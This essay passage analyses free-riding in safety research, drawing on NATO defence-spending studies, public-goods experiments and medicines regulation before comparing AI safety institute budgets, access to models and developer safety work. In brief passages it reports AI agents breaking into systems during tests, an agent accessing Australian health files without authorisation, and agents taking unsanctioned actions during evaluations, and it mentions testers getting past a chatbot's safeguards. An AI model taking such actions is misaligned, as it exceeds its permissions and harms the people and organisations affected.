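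Conditions on sharing a safety method are more useful when the method would let a rival deploy a system it has been holding back. The leader could ask for limits on how the rival uses the system, or for outside checks before each release. The leader needs a way to see whether the rival complies and something more to offer later, since it can't take back a method it has already explained. Allies may agree to such terms more easily than enemies would. That helps because a small improvement in safety is more likely to backfire between states that aren't hostile enough to take the risk already.

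The leader should withhold a safety method only if it would make a dangerous system just somewhat safer while removing the rival's main reason not to use the system, or if it would give away important capabilities. Even then, the leader may only need to withhold the method until further research makes it good enough to lower the total risk.

A leader will rarely know exactly what is holding a rival back. The most useful evidence is a system that the rival has built and tested but not released, especially if its own staff say it is too dangerous. Without such evidence, I lean towards sharing methods for systems already in use, since those systems pose a danger now and the rival's reaction is a guess.

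## What defence alliances and other shared research show about free-riding

Researchers have tested the free-riding model on military alliances since the 1960s. Most study NATO, which has one dominant member and budget records that go back to 1949. Its members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so each gets some protection from forces it didn't pay for.

### Do larger allies pay more than their share?

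Olson and Zeckhauser expected NATO's larger economies to spend a greater percentage of their income on defence. They ranked 14 members by national income and by the share of it that went to defence, using 1964 figures. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was statistically significant and held after they allowed for income per head.

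The result depends heavily on a few countries. The correlation drops to 0.19 without the United States and Luxembourg, which came first and last in both rankings, and rises to 0.73 without Portugal. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-largest share of it on defence, and some of its forces were fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO.

The relationship between size and spending also weakened over time. *Free-Riding in Alliances* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2015) reviews later work by Todd Sandler and John Forbes, who found a correlation of only 0.10 for 1975 and no significant one after 1967. Sandler and Forbes attributed this to a change in NATO's strategy. The alliance had relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, which protects every member at once. In 1967 it adopted a more flexible plan that gave conventional forces a larger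 role, and an army guarding one border does less to protect a distant ally. John Oneal and Paul Diehl accounted for more influences on spending and found that the effect of size shrank by about three-quarters after 1967. The effect seems to have grown again after 2002, during the war on terror.

Even a strong correlation between the size of NATO members and the share of income they spend on defence might not come from free-riding. The United States has military interests worldwide and would probably keep large forces without NATO. Oneal and Whatley (1996), in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88*, pointed out that researchers had rarely checked whether larger states also spend proportionally more when they have no allies. If they do, the correlation within NATO is only weak evidence of reliance on others.

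Josh Alley looked beyond NATO to 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. According to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances*, he compared changes in each member's military spending with its share of the alliance's total income, and found little evidence that smaller economies free-ride. Statecraft Lab (2021) suggests that security may be less of a public good than the theory assumes, or that allies bargain over who pays.

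### Do allies spend less when others spend more?

Plümper and Neumayer estimated how much 12 allies raised their military budgets between 1956 and 1988 in response to growth in American spending, and in response to growth in Soviet spending in years when it grew faster than American spending. They added the two responses together and called an ally a free-rider if the sum was below 1, which avoided comparing large countries with small ones. For example, an ally that raised its budget by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent of American growth, and by 0.4 percent for each 1 percent of Soviet growth, would score 0.7.

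By this standard, nearly all of the allies were free-riders. Portugal was not, and the result for West Germany depended on the statistical model. An ally's size made no difference to how much it free-rode, but with Portugal left out, allies that bordered the Soviet bloc or lay just across the water from it free-rode less.

However, the threshold of 1 favours the theory. An ally that ignored both superpowers would score zero and count as a heavy free-rider, whereas crowding-out requires an ally to cut its spending when the United States spends more. Plümper and Neumayer's separate estimates for growth in American spending give the theory weaker support. Belgium, France, the Netherlands and Turkey responded by holding back their spending, Canada and Portugal responded by spending more, and the other six allies had no clear response.

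In *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024) estimated that if all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1 percent, an ally cuts its own by about 0.02 percent at first and by 0.21 to 0.31 percent over 15 years. They followed 27 allies up to 2021, gave more weight to the spending of allies whose capitals were close together, and accounted for the tendency of a country's budget to resemble the previous year's. The finding held when they left out the United States and when they added Russian spending.

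This crowding-out is real but very small. NATO's members will together spend about $1,480 billion in 2026. If one ally spends $20 billion, a 1 percent rise by all the others adds about $14.6 billion. That ally would cut its own spending by about $60 million at most, or less than half a cent for each extra dollar the others spend. The budget model predicted a cut of nearly a full dollar for each extra dollar, until the ally's spending reached zero.

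Much of an ally's military spending evidently meets needs that other countries' forces don't meet. Pressure from the United States may also hide some crowding-out, because a leader that raises its own budget often demands that others do the same. The estimates can't distinguish a free-rider from a country that gets more for its money. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* argues that countries with many defence agreements spend less because cooperation lets them produce security more efficiently. If so, they are more like Apollo when it switched to Inspect than like free-riders.

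An ally may also contribute in ways that budgets don't show. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that European states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons as part of a Cold War bargain with the United States. If that is right, what looks like free-riding today is part of that bargain.

The strongest support for the theory comes from cases where researchers could see what a leader had asked for. Elias collected 144 requests that the United States made to its local allies during the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. When it asked them to contribute to security that both sides would share, they had a 45 percent chance of free-riding. As the theory predicts, that chance depended on whether the United States could exclude them from the benefit. But these allies were fighting for survival in their own countries, and some may have lacked the means to do what the United States asked.

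### The Hague pledge

NATO's members agreed in 2014 to aim to spend 2 percent of national income on defence. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, they raised the target to 5 percent by 2035, according to NATO (2026). At least 3.5 percent is for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5 percent can go to related purposes, including protecting infrastructure and strengthening the arms industry. Each government submits a yearly plan for reaching the core target, and the allies will review progress in 2029. Spain obtained an exemption.

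The European allies and Canada have quickly raised their defence spending, from 1.4 percent of their income in 2014 to 2.3 percent in 2025, when their budgets grew by nearly 20 percent after inflation. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports NATO's estimate of 2.53 percent for 2026. Their share of the alliance's total spending has grown from 30 percent in 2021 to about 43 percent. Only Slovenia is expected to miss the old 2 percent target this year, though ICDS warns that Czechia might as well.

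The countries that spend the largest shares are now very different from the ones in Olson and Zeckhauser's data:

| 1964 | Share of national income | 2026 (estimate) | Share of national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | Lithuania | 5.3% |
| Portugal | 7.7% | Estonia | 5.1% |
| United Kingdom | 7.0% | Latvia | 4.9% |
| France | 6.7% | Poland | 4.7% |
| Turkey | 5.8% | Greece | 3.7% |

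Three of the smallest economies in the alliance lead the 2026 list. The theory predicts the reverse for countries with equal concerns, but Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland all border Russia or its ally Belarus and have more to lose from a Russian attack than Portugal or Canada does. Olson and Zeckhauser allowed for the possibility that a small, exposed country has the most at stake. However, stakes are so hard to measure that almost any ranking can be made to fit the theory afterwards.

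A shared threat also makes crowding-out hard to see. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit* (2026) reports that the European allies and Canada raised their spending by 54 percent after inflation between 2022 and 2025, while the United States added nearly $59 billion. They all spent more because Russia had invaded Ukraine, but someone looking only at the budgets might conclude that American spending encourages European spending.

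American policy changed over the same period. The US government has demanded larger European budgets and announced a review of its forces in Europe, and allies that doubt its protection have reason to buy their own. A follower that expects to lose access to the leader's work would do the same. The exposed countries have raised their spending most, but they have the most to fear from both Russia and an American withdrawal, so the two motives can't be separated by looking at their budgets. Canada is a little more informative, since it is far from the fighting and still added about $19 billion between 2022 and 2025, more than Poland did. Pressure from the United States probably explains part of the increase.

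Domestic arms industries also make the figures harder to interpret. A government that orders warships from its own shipyards gets jobs and export sales as well as defence. Larger economies are more likely to have such shipyards, so they can look generous to the alliance when they are partly supporting their own firms. Greece has a different private motive, its rivalry with fellow NATO member Turkey. Greece was the only ally whose defence spending didn't outpace inflation between 2022 and 2025, yet it spends a larger share of its income on defence than most allies.

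It is too early to judge the pledge. Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) describes progress as uneven, and the EU's members alone would have to raise defence spending from €381 billion in 2025 to about €635 billion to reach 3.5 percent, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. Governments also have an incentive to relabel existing projects as defence-related, and the official figures don't yet track the 1.5 percent category. NATO also revises the core figures. CSIS reported before this July's summit that every ally with armed forces had reached 2 percent in 2025, but NATO's revised figures put Albania, Czechia and Slovenia below that level.

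### What people do in laboratory experiments

In an experiment everyone faces the same incentives, so differences in threat or industry can't explain the results. Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr gave 44 students 20 tokens each and put them in groups of four (*Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, 2001). A student could keep a token or put it into a common project, which paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Contributing a token therefore left the student 0.6 tokens worse off but gave the group 1.6 tokens in total. If all four contributed everything, each would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

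Each student also filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. The experimenters applied one randomly chosen member's table in each group, which gave students a financial reason to answer honestly. About 30 percent of the students would give nothing whatever the others did. Half gave more when the others gave more, though usually a bit less than the others' average. A further 14 percent matched the others up to a point and then cut back.

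A few free-riders can lead people who are willing to cooperate to give less. Suppose three members of a group of four each give 90 percent of what the other members averaged in the last round, and the fourth never gives anything. If the three start at 10 tokens each, they give 6 in the second round, 3.6 in the third and about 2 in the fourth. Contributions in repeated experiments of this kind usually fall over time.

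The sample was small, the stakes were low and all the participants were students in Switzerland. Later experiments have included thousands of people, and a 2018 review of them by Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk found that conditional cooperators were still the most common type, while only about one person in five was a free-rider. A bigger problem is applying these results to governments, because ministers answer to voters and finance ministries and may be less willing than a student to pay for fairness.

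James Andreoni tested crowding-out in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (1993). Some groups gave voluntarily to a common fund. In others, he first moved two tokens from each person into the fund, then let people add more. Standard theory predicts that people who had planned to give more than two tokens will cut their voluntary giving by exactly two, leaving the total unchanged. They cut it by about 1.4, so crowding-out was about 71 percent.

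That is far more crowding-out than anyone has found in NATO. The tokens were perfect substitutes for each other, unlike Danish frigates and American bombers. This suggests that crowding-out depends a good deal on how alike the contributions are. People may also enjoy giving for its own sake, and a forced contribution doesn't replace that pleasure. However, Andreoni taxed the same people whose giving he measured. A follower is in a slightly different position, since the leader's contribution costs it nothing.

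### Who pays for drug research?

New medicines benefit patients everywhere, but RAND researchers estimated in 2024 that brand-name drugs cost about three times as much in the United States as in other rich countries, even after discounts. In 2018, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that Americans provide over 70 percent of drug companies' profits on patented medicines in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, although the United States has about a third of the group's economic output. American politicians of both parties have accused other countries of free-riding on the research that these profits pay for.

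Donald Light and Joel Lexchin rejected the accusation in the *British Medical Journal* in 2005. They argued that companies in countries with lower prices recover their research costs from domestic sales, and that British firms put a larger share of those sales into research than American firms did. In 2017, Nancy Yu and colleagues reported that 15 large companies earned about $116 billion extra from higher American prices in 2015 but spent about $76 billion on research worldwide, so a good part of the extra money didn't pay for research.

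Higher foreign prices would probably lead to some additional drug research, because companies decide what to develop by what they expect to earn. Estimates of how much vary widely. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn (2004) found that a market 1 percent larger attracts at least 4 percent more new drugs, while Pierre Dubois and colleagues (2015) put the figure at about 0.23 percent.

The accusation also needs evidence that foreign governments pay less because Americans pay more. A health service that buys for a whole country would bargain hard whatever Americans paid. Some price differences are sensible. A poor country that pays a little more than the cost of making a pill contributes something to research, and it might buy no pills at the American price.

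Pressure from a leader can make a follower pay more. In December 2025 Britain agreed to pay about 25 percent more for new medicines, and the United States agreed to exempt British medicines from tariffs. This looks like the bargaining over NATO budgets. It doesn't prove that Britain had been relying on American prices, since a country may give in to a tariff threat for reasons unrelated to drug research.

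Drug research is a less useful comparison for published safety research, because a company with a patent can refuse to sell its drug to a country that offers too little.

### How small medicines regulators rely on larger ones

Regulators check whether a medicine works and is safe before a company can sell it. A full review takes specialists many months, and most countries don't have enough specialists. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on good reliance practices encourages regulators to give significant weight to another agency's assessment, but each regulator remains responsible for its own decisions.

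Singapore has used this approach for years. Its regulator has a short list of trusted agencies, including those of the United States and the European Union. If at least two of them have approved a drug, the regulator can check their full assessment reports instead of starting again. It aims to finish in 60 working days, compared with 270 for a full review. The World Health Organization shares its own assessments in confidence with regulators in poorer countries, which aim to decide within 90 days.

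The drug regulators of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland can split one application between them, with each agency reviewing a part and commenting on the rest. Each country then decides for itself whether to approve the drug.

A large medicines regulator loses little when smaller ones use its reviews, because it would have done the work anyway to protect its own population, often with fees from the company. The smaller regulator can then specialise in work nobody else will do, such as looking for counterfeits or checking how a medicine keeps in a hot climate. If it does, it is relying sensibly on the larger agency rather than free-riding. Singapore's regulator uses other agencies' reviews and has kept its own skill. In 2022 it became the first in the world to receive the World Health Organization's highest rating.

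This evidence is limited because it comes largely from target times and a few well-run agencies. There is much more information about approval speed than about whether relying regulators make more mistakes or how they use the time they save.

Thalidomide shows the danger of relying too much on other countries' judgments of a drug's safety. West German pharmacies began selling it in 1957, and dozens of countries followed. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration refused to accept the foreign experience as proof of safety and kept asking for more data. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but very few in the United States. Singapore's requirement for two approvals and complete reports offers some protection against a repeat, unless both agencies trusted the same flawed study.

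### What carries over to AI safety

The NATO studies suggest that a state's size and budget are not enough to identify it as a free-rider. A small state that spends little on AI safety may see less danger in AI, and a large state that spends a lot may be doing so to support its own AI industry. Changes in spending over time are more informative, but only if researchers can separate the effect of the leader's spending from the effect of a scare that made everyone spend more. A serious AI accident would probably raise safety budgets in many countries at once, as the invasion of Ukraine raised defence budgets, and hide any crowding-out by the leader's spending.

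The tiny offset in NATO offers little reassurance about AI. Published safety research is more like Andreoni's tokens than an army, so crowding-out could be a good deal larger where followers can use the leader's work as it stands, though it should be smaller for work that depends on a country's own language or infrastructure.

The experiments also suggest that a leader can encourage followers to contribute by contributing visibly, and that followers become discouraged if they see others giving nothing. Both effects depend on people knowing what others contribute. NATO has used a common definition of defence spending since 1963, which specifies exactly how to count pensions and research. Governments have no such definition for AI safety, so even a follower that wants to match the leader can't easily tell what would count as matching.

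Medicines regulators offer the most practical model of planned reliance, but they have two advantages over AI safety institutes. First, they can refuse to approve a drug until the company hands over its data, whereas an institute often depends on a developer's cooperation. Second, a pill approved in one country is chemically the same in another, while a developer can change a model after a test or sell it with different safeguards in different places. An institute that relies on another's results would need to know which version the tests covered and which safeguards were on, and to check again after each major update.

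## What states spend on AI safety and whom they rely on

AI safety spending has no shared definition, so the budgets governments give their AI safety institutes are the easiest figures to compare. They leave out safety work in universities, intelligence agencies and other ministries. But the institutes do much of the public testing that other governments can use, and their budgets are the closest equivalent to the military budgets in the NATO studies.

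### What the British and American institutes get

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which runs the UK AI Security Institute, allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). This is a 9 percent cut before inflation, and the ministry described the money as maintaining current operations. Newspaper figures for the institute conflict because they cover different periods. Mint's *AI oversight* reported an annual budget of about £66 million, but also that the institute got £240 million from the government in 2025, which matches the total planned for the four years after 2025/26.

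A New York Times report from May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, gave a total of £360 million without breaking it down. The total probably includes money spent since the institute opened in November 2023. The official figures for 2025 to 2030 come to £306 million, which would leave £54 million for the institute's first 17 months, a plausible amount for a body that was still hiring. The total is not the sum of the £240 million and the £120 million that the government promised the institute in October 2026, because the report came out five months before that promise.

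The government announced the extra £120 million on 24 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which didn't give the period the money covers. If the ministry spreads it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will get £100 million a year.

The US institute is CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The following table takes the British economy as about $4 trillion, the American one as about $31 trillion, and a pound as $1.33:

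| Institute | Period | Budget per year | Per $1 million of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2025/26 | £66 million ($88 million) | $22 |
| UK | 2026/27 to 2029/30, as planned in 2025 | £60 million ($80 million) | $20 |
| UK | From 2027/28, if the extra money is spread over three years | £100 million ($133 million) | $33 |
| US | Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | $0.32 |

Britain spends about 60 times as much on its AI safety institute, relative to the size of its economy, as the United States spends on its own. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The American centre is "tiny", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

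Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore also have institutes. The table lacks comparable budgets for them, the EU and South Korea, so it can't show how much the likely followers spend. A Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, describes the British institute as the best-funded government body of its kind. A smaller country could still be spending a larger share of its GDP. Singapore's economy is about a seventh the size of Britain's, so it would need to spend about $12 million a year to match the share of GDP that Britain plans to spend.

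China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), has no budget or staff of its own in the usual sense. According to ChinaTalk, it launched in February 2025 as a network of people already employed by universities and state-backed research bodies. The Chinese state funds safety research, but mostly inside organisations that also do much other work. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Shanghai AI Laboratory's budget goes to safety, for example, because the laboratory also builds its own models.

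Even the British figure excludes the institute's priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and most of the AI security package in the October 2026 Budget. *Budget Bytes* (techUK, 2026) puts that package at over £415 million. Besides the institute's £120 million, it includes £165 million for protection against biological threats, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £60 million for cyber defence. Most of this would protect Britain from attacks without making any AI system safer. A government could still label all of it AI safety to look generous, much as NATO members can relabel a bridge as a defence project.

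### Does the country with the most at stake pay the most?

The alliance model predicts that a state with a larger economy spends a larger share of it on AI safety. The US economy is nearly eight times the size of Britain's, so if Britain spends $80 million a year, the US government should spend more than $620 million, but it spends $10 million. This is even odder because most of the leading developers are American and a serious accident might well happen in the United States first.

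Counting private money brings the comparison closer to the prediction. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety. If half of the lowest estimate is American, the United States spends about $135 million in total, which is more than the British government spends but only about a fifth as much as a share of the economy. Even if all of the highest estimate were American, the total would be $610 million, just short of what the model requires, and British charities spend money on safety too. Whether the pattern holds therefore depends on what American companies spend on their own safety research. A few hundred million dollars a year would be enough to restore it.

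That would be weaker support for the model than it seems, since companies do much of their safety work to protect their own sales. Private research might also explain why the public budget is so small, if the US government is relying on American companies and charities. But some of those companies don't seem to see their work as a replacement for the government's. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A developer's research also can't easily replace an independent check on that developer. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, made this point when he said companies can't "mark their own homework".

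### When London or Washington changed course

The model also predicts that a follower spends more when a leader spends less. Britain's 2025 plans included a cut from £66 million to £60 million, a difference of about $8 million. If the American government had offset the cut dollar for dollar, its centre's budget would have nearly doubled, but the budget stayed at $10 million. This is weak evidence against crowding-out, because few people in Washington can have noticed so small a change and the British government has since promised more money.

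In April 2026 the American government hired a director for its centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In October, the White House was planning to take on three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The centre's budget hadn't changed, but any foreign government that used its findings was no longer getting them.

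Britain increased its own institute's funding that same month. That is the response the model predicts, but several other things had happened by then:

- Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.
- The White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from British testers.
- Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.
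- Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had given his AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table.

In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government gave its reasons and said the wider package would make Britain less dependent on other countries. The minister's remarks about dependence concerned technology built overseas, and his remedies were British science, chips and AI companies, so they are weak evidence that Britain was acting as a follower preparing to lose access. I think the incidents would have led to a larger budget even if the American centre had kept publishing.

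In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. If other governments had relied on British research into biased models, some of them would probably have started paying for their own after that. But the minister also said that the institute's work wouldn't change, so they may have had little to replace.

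Other governments have responded to British spending most clearly by starting their own institutes. Ten countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, went to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders. Australia opened its institute in 2026, and by May the two institutes had agreed to deepen their partnership.

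In these cases a leader's spending seems to have encouraged followers to begin, perhaps because they became convinced of the danger or saw what an institute could do. British software also made it cheaper to start. Crowding-out may still have kept the new institutes small. To measure that, we would need several years of budgets for each follower and a cut by a leader that didn't coincide with a scare. No such cut has happened yet, so we can't tell from the data whether governments free-ride on each other's safety research.

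### A chain of dependence

Dependence is easier to see in who gets access to models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release publicly because the model might find and exploit flaws in computer networks worldwide. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to test it. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

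Liz Kendall, the technology secretary at the time, said that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Any of those countries that wanted a government assessment of Mythos from outside the United States could get one only from the British institute, which itself depended on Anthropic.

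The institute can't make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. The institute also doesn't learn how companies train their best models, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Other governments therefore get only part of the institute's information, which is already incomplete because developers don't share everything with it.

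Voluntary access worked for almost three years because developers also gained from it. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. Its staff got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, then gave the company the results so that it could fix the problem. Testing of that quality is expensive, and British taxpayers paid for it, so judging by this work alone, the companies were relying on Britain for safety research.

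In September 2026 the arrangement temporarily broke down. Anthropic didn't give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. News then emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to an American official cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the government wanted to secure its own systems first.

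The US government dropped the request 17 days after it became public, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Earlier in the year it had temporarily limited foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) noted.

The model predicts that a follower will start paying for its own research if a leader shuts it out. That assumes money can replace what the follower has lost. Britain already had the testers and the software, and a larger research budget couldn't have bought it access to Mythos 5.1. It needed a law, an agreement with Washington, or something the companies wanted badly enough to keep sharing. Britain can therefore lead the world in testing and still depend on others for access to models.

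### The directors' letter

On 30 November 2026 the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The institute's two directors were highly uncertain but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come a lot closer in recent months.

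That weekend, Burnham had also asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research. A prime minister without an institute would have had to rely much more on what the companies told him. Another country's test results can't fully replace a national institute, because they don't give a government its own advisers to question.

Other governments can read the letter for free, and some may conclude that they have more at stake than they thought. Burnham also offered them the institute's expertise, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. That offer could raise or lower their own budgets. A government that sends staff to learn from the British testers may end up with a team that can do more of its own work, while one that only asks the British for an opinion has less reason to hire anyone.

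### Why else a government might spend little

Lack of money is a poor explanation for why rich countries spend so little on AI safety research. The £240 million planned for the British institute is about 0.4 percent of what its ministry expects to spend on research over the same four years, and the national weather service gets more than five times as much. Australia or France could pay for an institute of that size without much trouble, though a country that struggles to fund its hospitals might not be able to.

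Staff are harder to find. The British institute pays everyone except its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector. If every government tried to build a large institute at once, they would mostly compete for the same few people, and relying on an existing team might be better. But Britain assembled more than 100 technical staff in about three years, so a government that makes the job attractive can find people.

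A government with no frontier developer on its territory may also have little use for the research. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers governments in this position, including the EU, that still matter as markets or rule-makers. Sixteen of the twenty had addressed at least three of the study's four areas: assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22 percent of the provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, no government in the study legally required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost no evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

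If an institute in such a country discovers a dangerous flaw in an American model, it can tell the developer and warn its own public, but it can't order the company to fix the flaw. Its research is therefore worth less to its own government than it would be to one that could stop the release, which may explain a low budget without any free-riding. The government still has reason to spend something, because it has to decide which models its hospitals may use and how to protect its networks. Schwab and colleagues counted legal provisions, not money, so their study can't show how much this limited power over developers affects budgets.

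Some governments may spend little because they don't believe in the danger, but scepticism in the White House can't explain why the American centre's budget was low to begin with. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2024, under President Biden, whose administration had created it. President Trump has since dismissed the idea of international guardrails and called fears about AI a hoax, which may help to keep the budget low now. Many members of Congress want the centre to have more. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would provide $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

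Disbelief in the risk would also be a weak explanation for a lack of safety research in the 20 countries that joined the EU in a 2026 statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led them, and Australia, Canada and Singapore took part, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Signing a statement takes little effort, but a signatory that did little safety research and had the means to do more would be a better candidate for free-riding than a government that doubted the risk.

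In China, the law limits who can pay for safety research. ChinaTalk argues that independent safety groups there lack money more than they lack interest. The 2016 Charity Law placed charities under Communist Party leadership and required them to register and accept supervision. Another law passed that year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public security authorities supervise them. Many Chinese nonprofits had received 80 to 90 percent of their funding from abroad, but within a few years about the same share came from Chinese sources. Charitable giving is also smaller in China, at about $21 billion in 2023 compared with $557 billion in the United States.

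A young Chinese researcher who wants to work on AI safety may therefore find no one able to pay for it. This isn't free-riding, because the lack of funding doesn't depend on what Western researchers publish. But the charity laws don't stop the Chinese government from spending its own money, and it chose not to give CnAISDA a separate budget. It may prefer to run safety work through existing bodies, give other goals priority, or expect to learn enough from foreign papers. The budgets don't show which of these motives explain the choice.

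### Should those who create the risk pay?

There is a moral objection to calling any of these countries free-riders. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files in an Australian government portal for health data. Australian officials disclosed the breach in September, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Australia had no say in how OpenAI trained or contained the model. It seems perverse to tell the victim of such an accident it should contribute more to preventing the next one. On this view, OpenAI should pay for the damage and for the research needed to avoid more of it, and perhaps the United States should too, since it lets the company operate.

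The four-state example shows how strong this objection can be. The leader there had a stake of 100 and each of the three followers had a stake of 40. Suppose the followers' stakes consist entirely of harm they would suffer from the leader's AI. If the leader had to compensate them in full, that harm would add 120 to its own stake, bringing it to 220. The leader would then pay for 220 units of research by itself, which is the efficient amount. The followers would contribute nothing, and nobody could reasonably complain.

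It is hard to make the leader pay. Schwab and colleagues say governments like Australia's have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can't license or tax. Australia could sue, negotiate or restrict sales of the company's products, but each of these is slow or costly. Compensation is least reliable for the largest disasters.

It isn't always clear who should pay, either. An attack in November 2026 forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take some of its services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities didn't yet know who they were, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. If they turn out to be criminals who misused a foreign model, the developer may share responsibility with them. Safety testing can also do harm. The British institute recorded 19 cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned action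 against real systems or people during ten of its own evaluation runs. By the same principle, the institute should pay for any damage it caused, even though it ran those evaluations to make AI safer.

Full compensation would also weaken a victim's reasons to protect itself. A ministry that expects OpenAI to pay for every intrusion has less reason to secure its websites, even when it could do so cheaply. An efficient rule would leave potential victims with a reason to take the precautions that are easier for them than for the developer.

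I find the objection convincing about who owes what for the Australian breach. A developer that causes an accident should bear the cost, and a country's small research budget doesn't reduce what it is owed. But Australia also faces dangers that no developer can be made to pay for, such as fraud by criminals it can't trace, and research by others helps protect it from these. It could therefore be a victim of the breach and still free-ride on research into other dangers. To be fair, its contribution should be judged only on whether it does its part against harm that nobody else should pay for.

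## What developers spend on safety research and how much they reuse

Frontier developers rarely publish what they spend on safety research, so outsiders have to judge it from papers, policies and occasional figures on staff or computing power. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compiles much of this evidence for nine companies, using information gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators.

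| Developer | Safety papers, January 2025 to May 2026 | Latest safety framework | Grade for existential safety | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28 | April 2026 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 16 | April 2026 | D | C |
| OpenAI | 14 | April 2025 | D+ | C |
| Meta | 4 | April 2026 | F | D+ |
| Alibaba | 3 | None | F | D- |
| Z.ai | 0 | None | F | D- |
| xAI | 0 | August 2025 | F | F |
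| DeepSeek | 0 | None | F | F |
| Mistral | 0 | None | F | F |

A safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The grade for existential safety covers a company's preparation for AI that could match or surpass people.

### Papers, staff and computing power

The paper count covers research on extreme risks, including work on interpretability, ways to oversee advanced models, and tests for dangerous abilities. It leaves out model cards, in which companies report a new model's test results, and papers on hallucinations. Each paper counts as one, whether it took two people a month or thirty people a year, and unpublished company research isn't counted.

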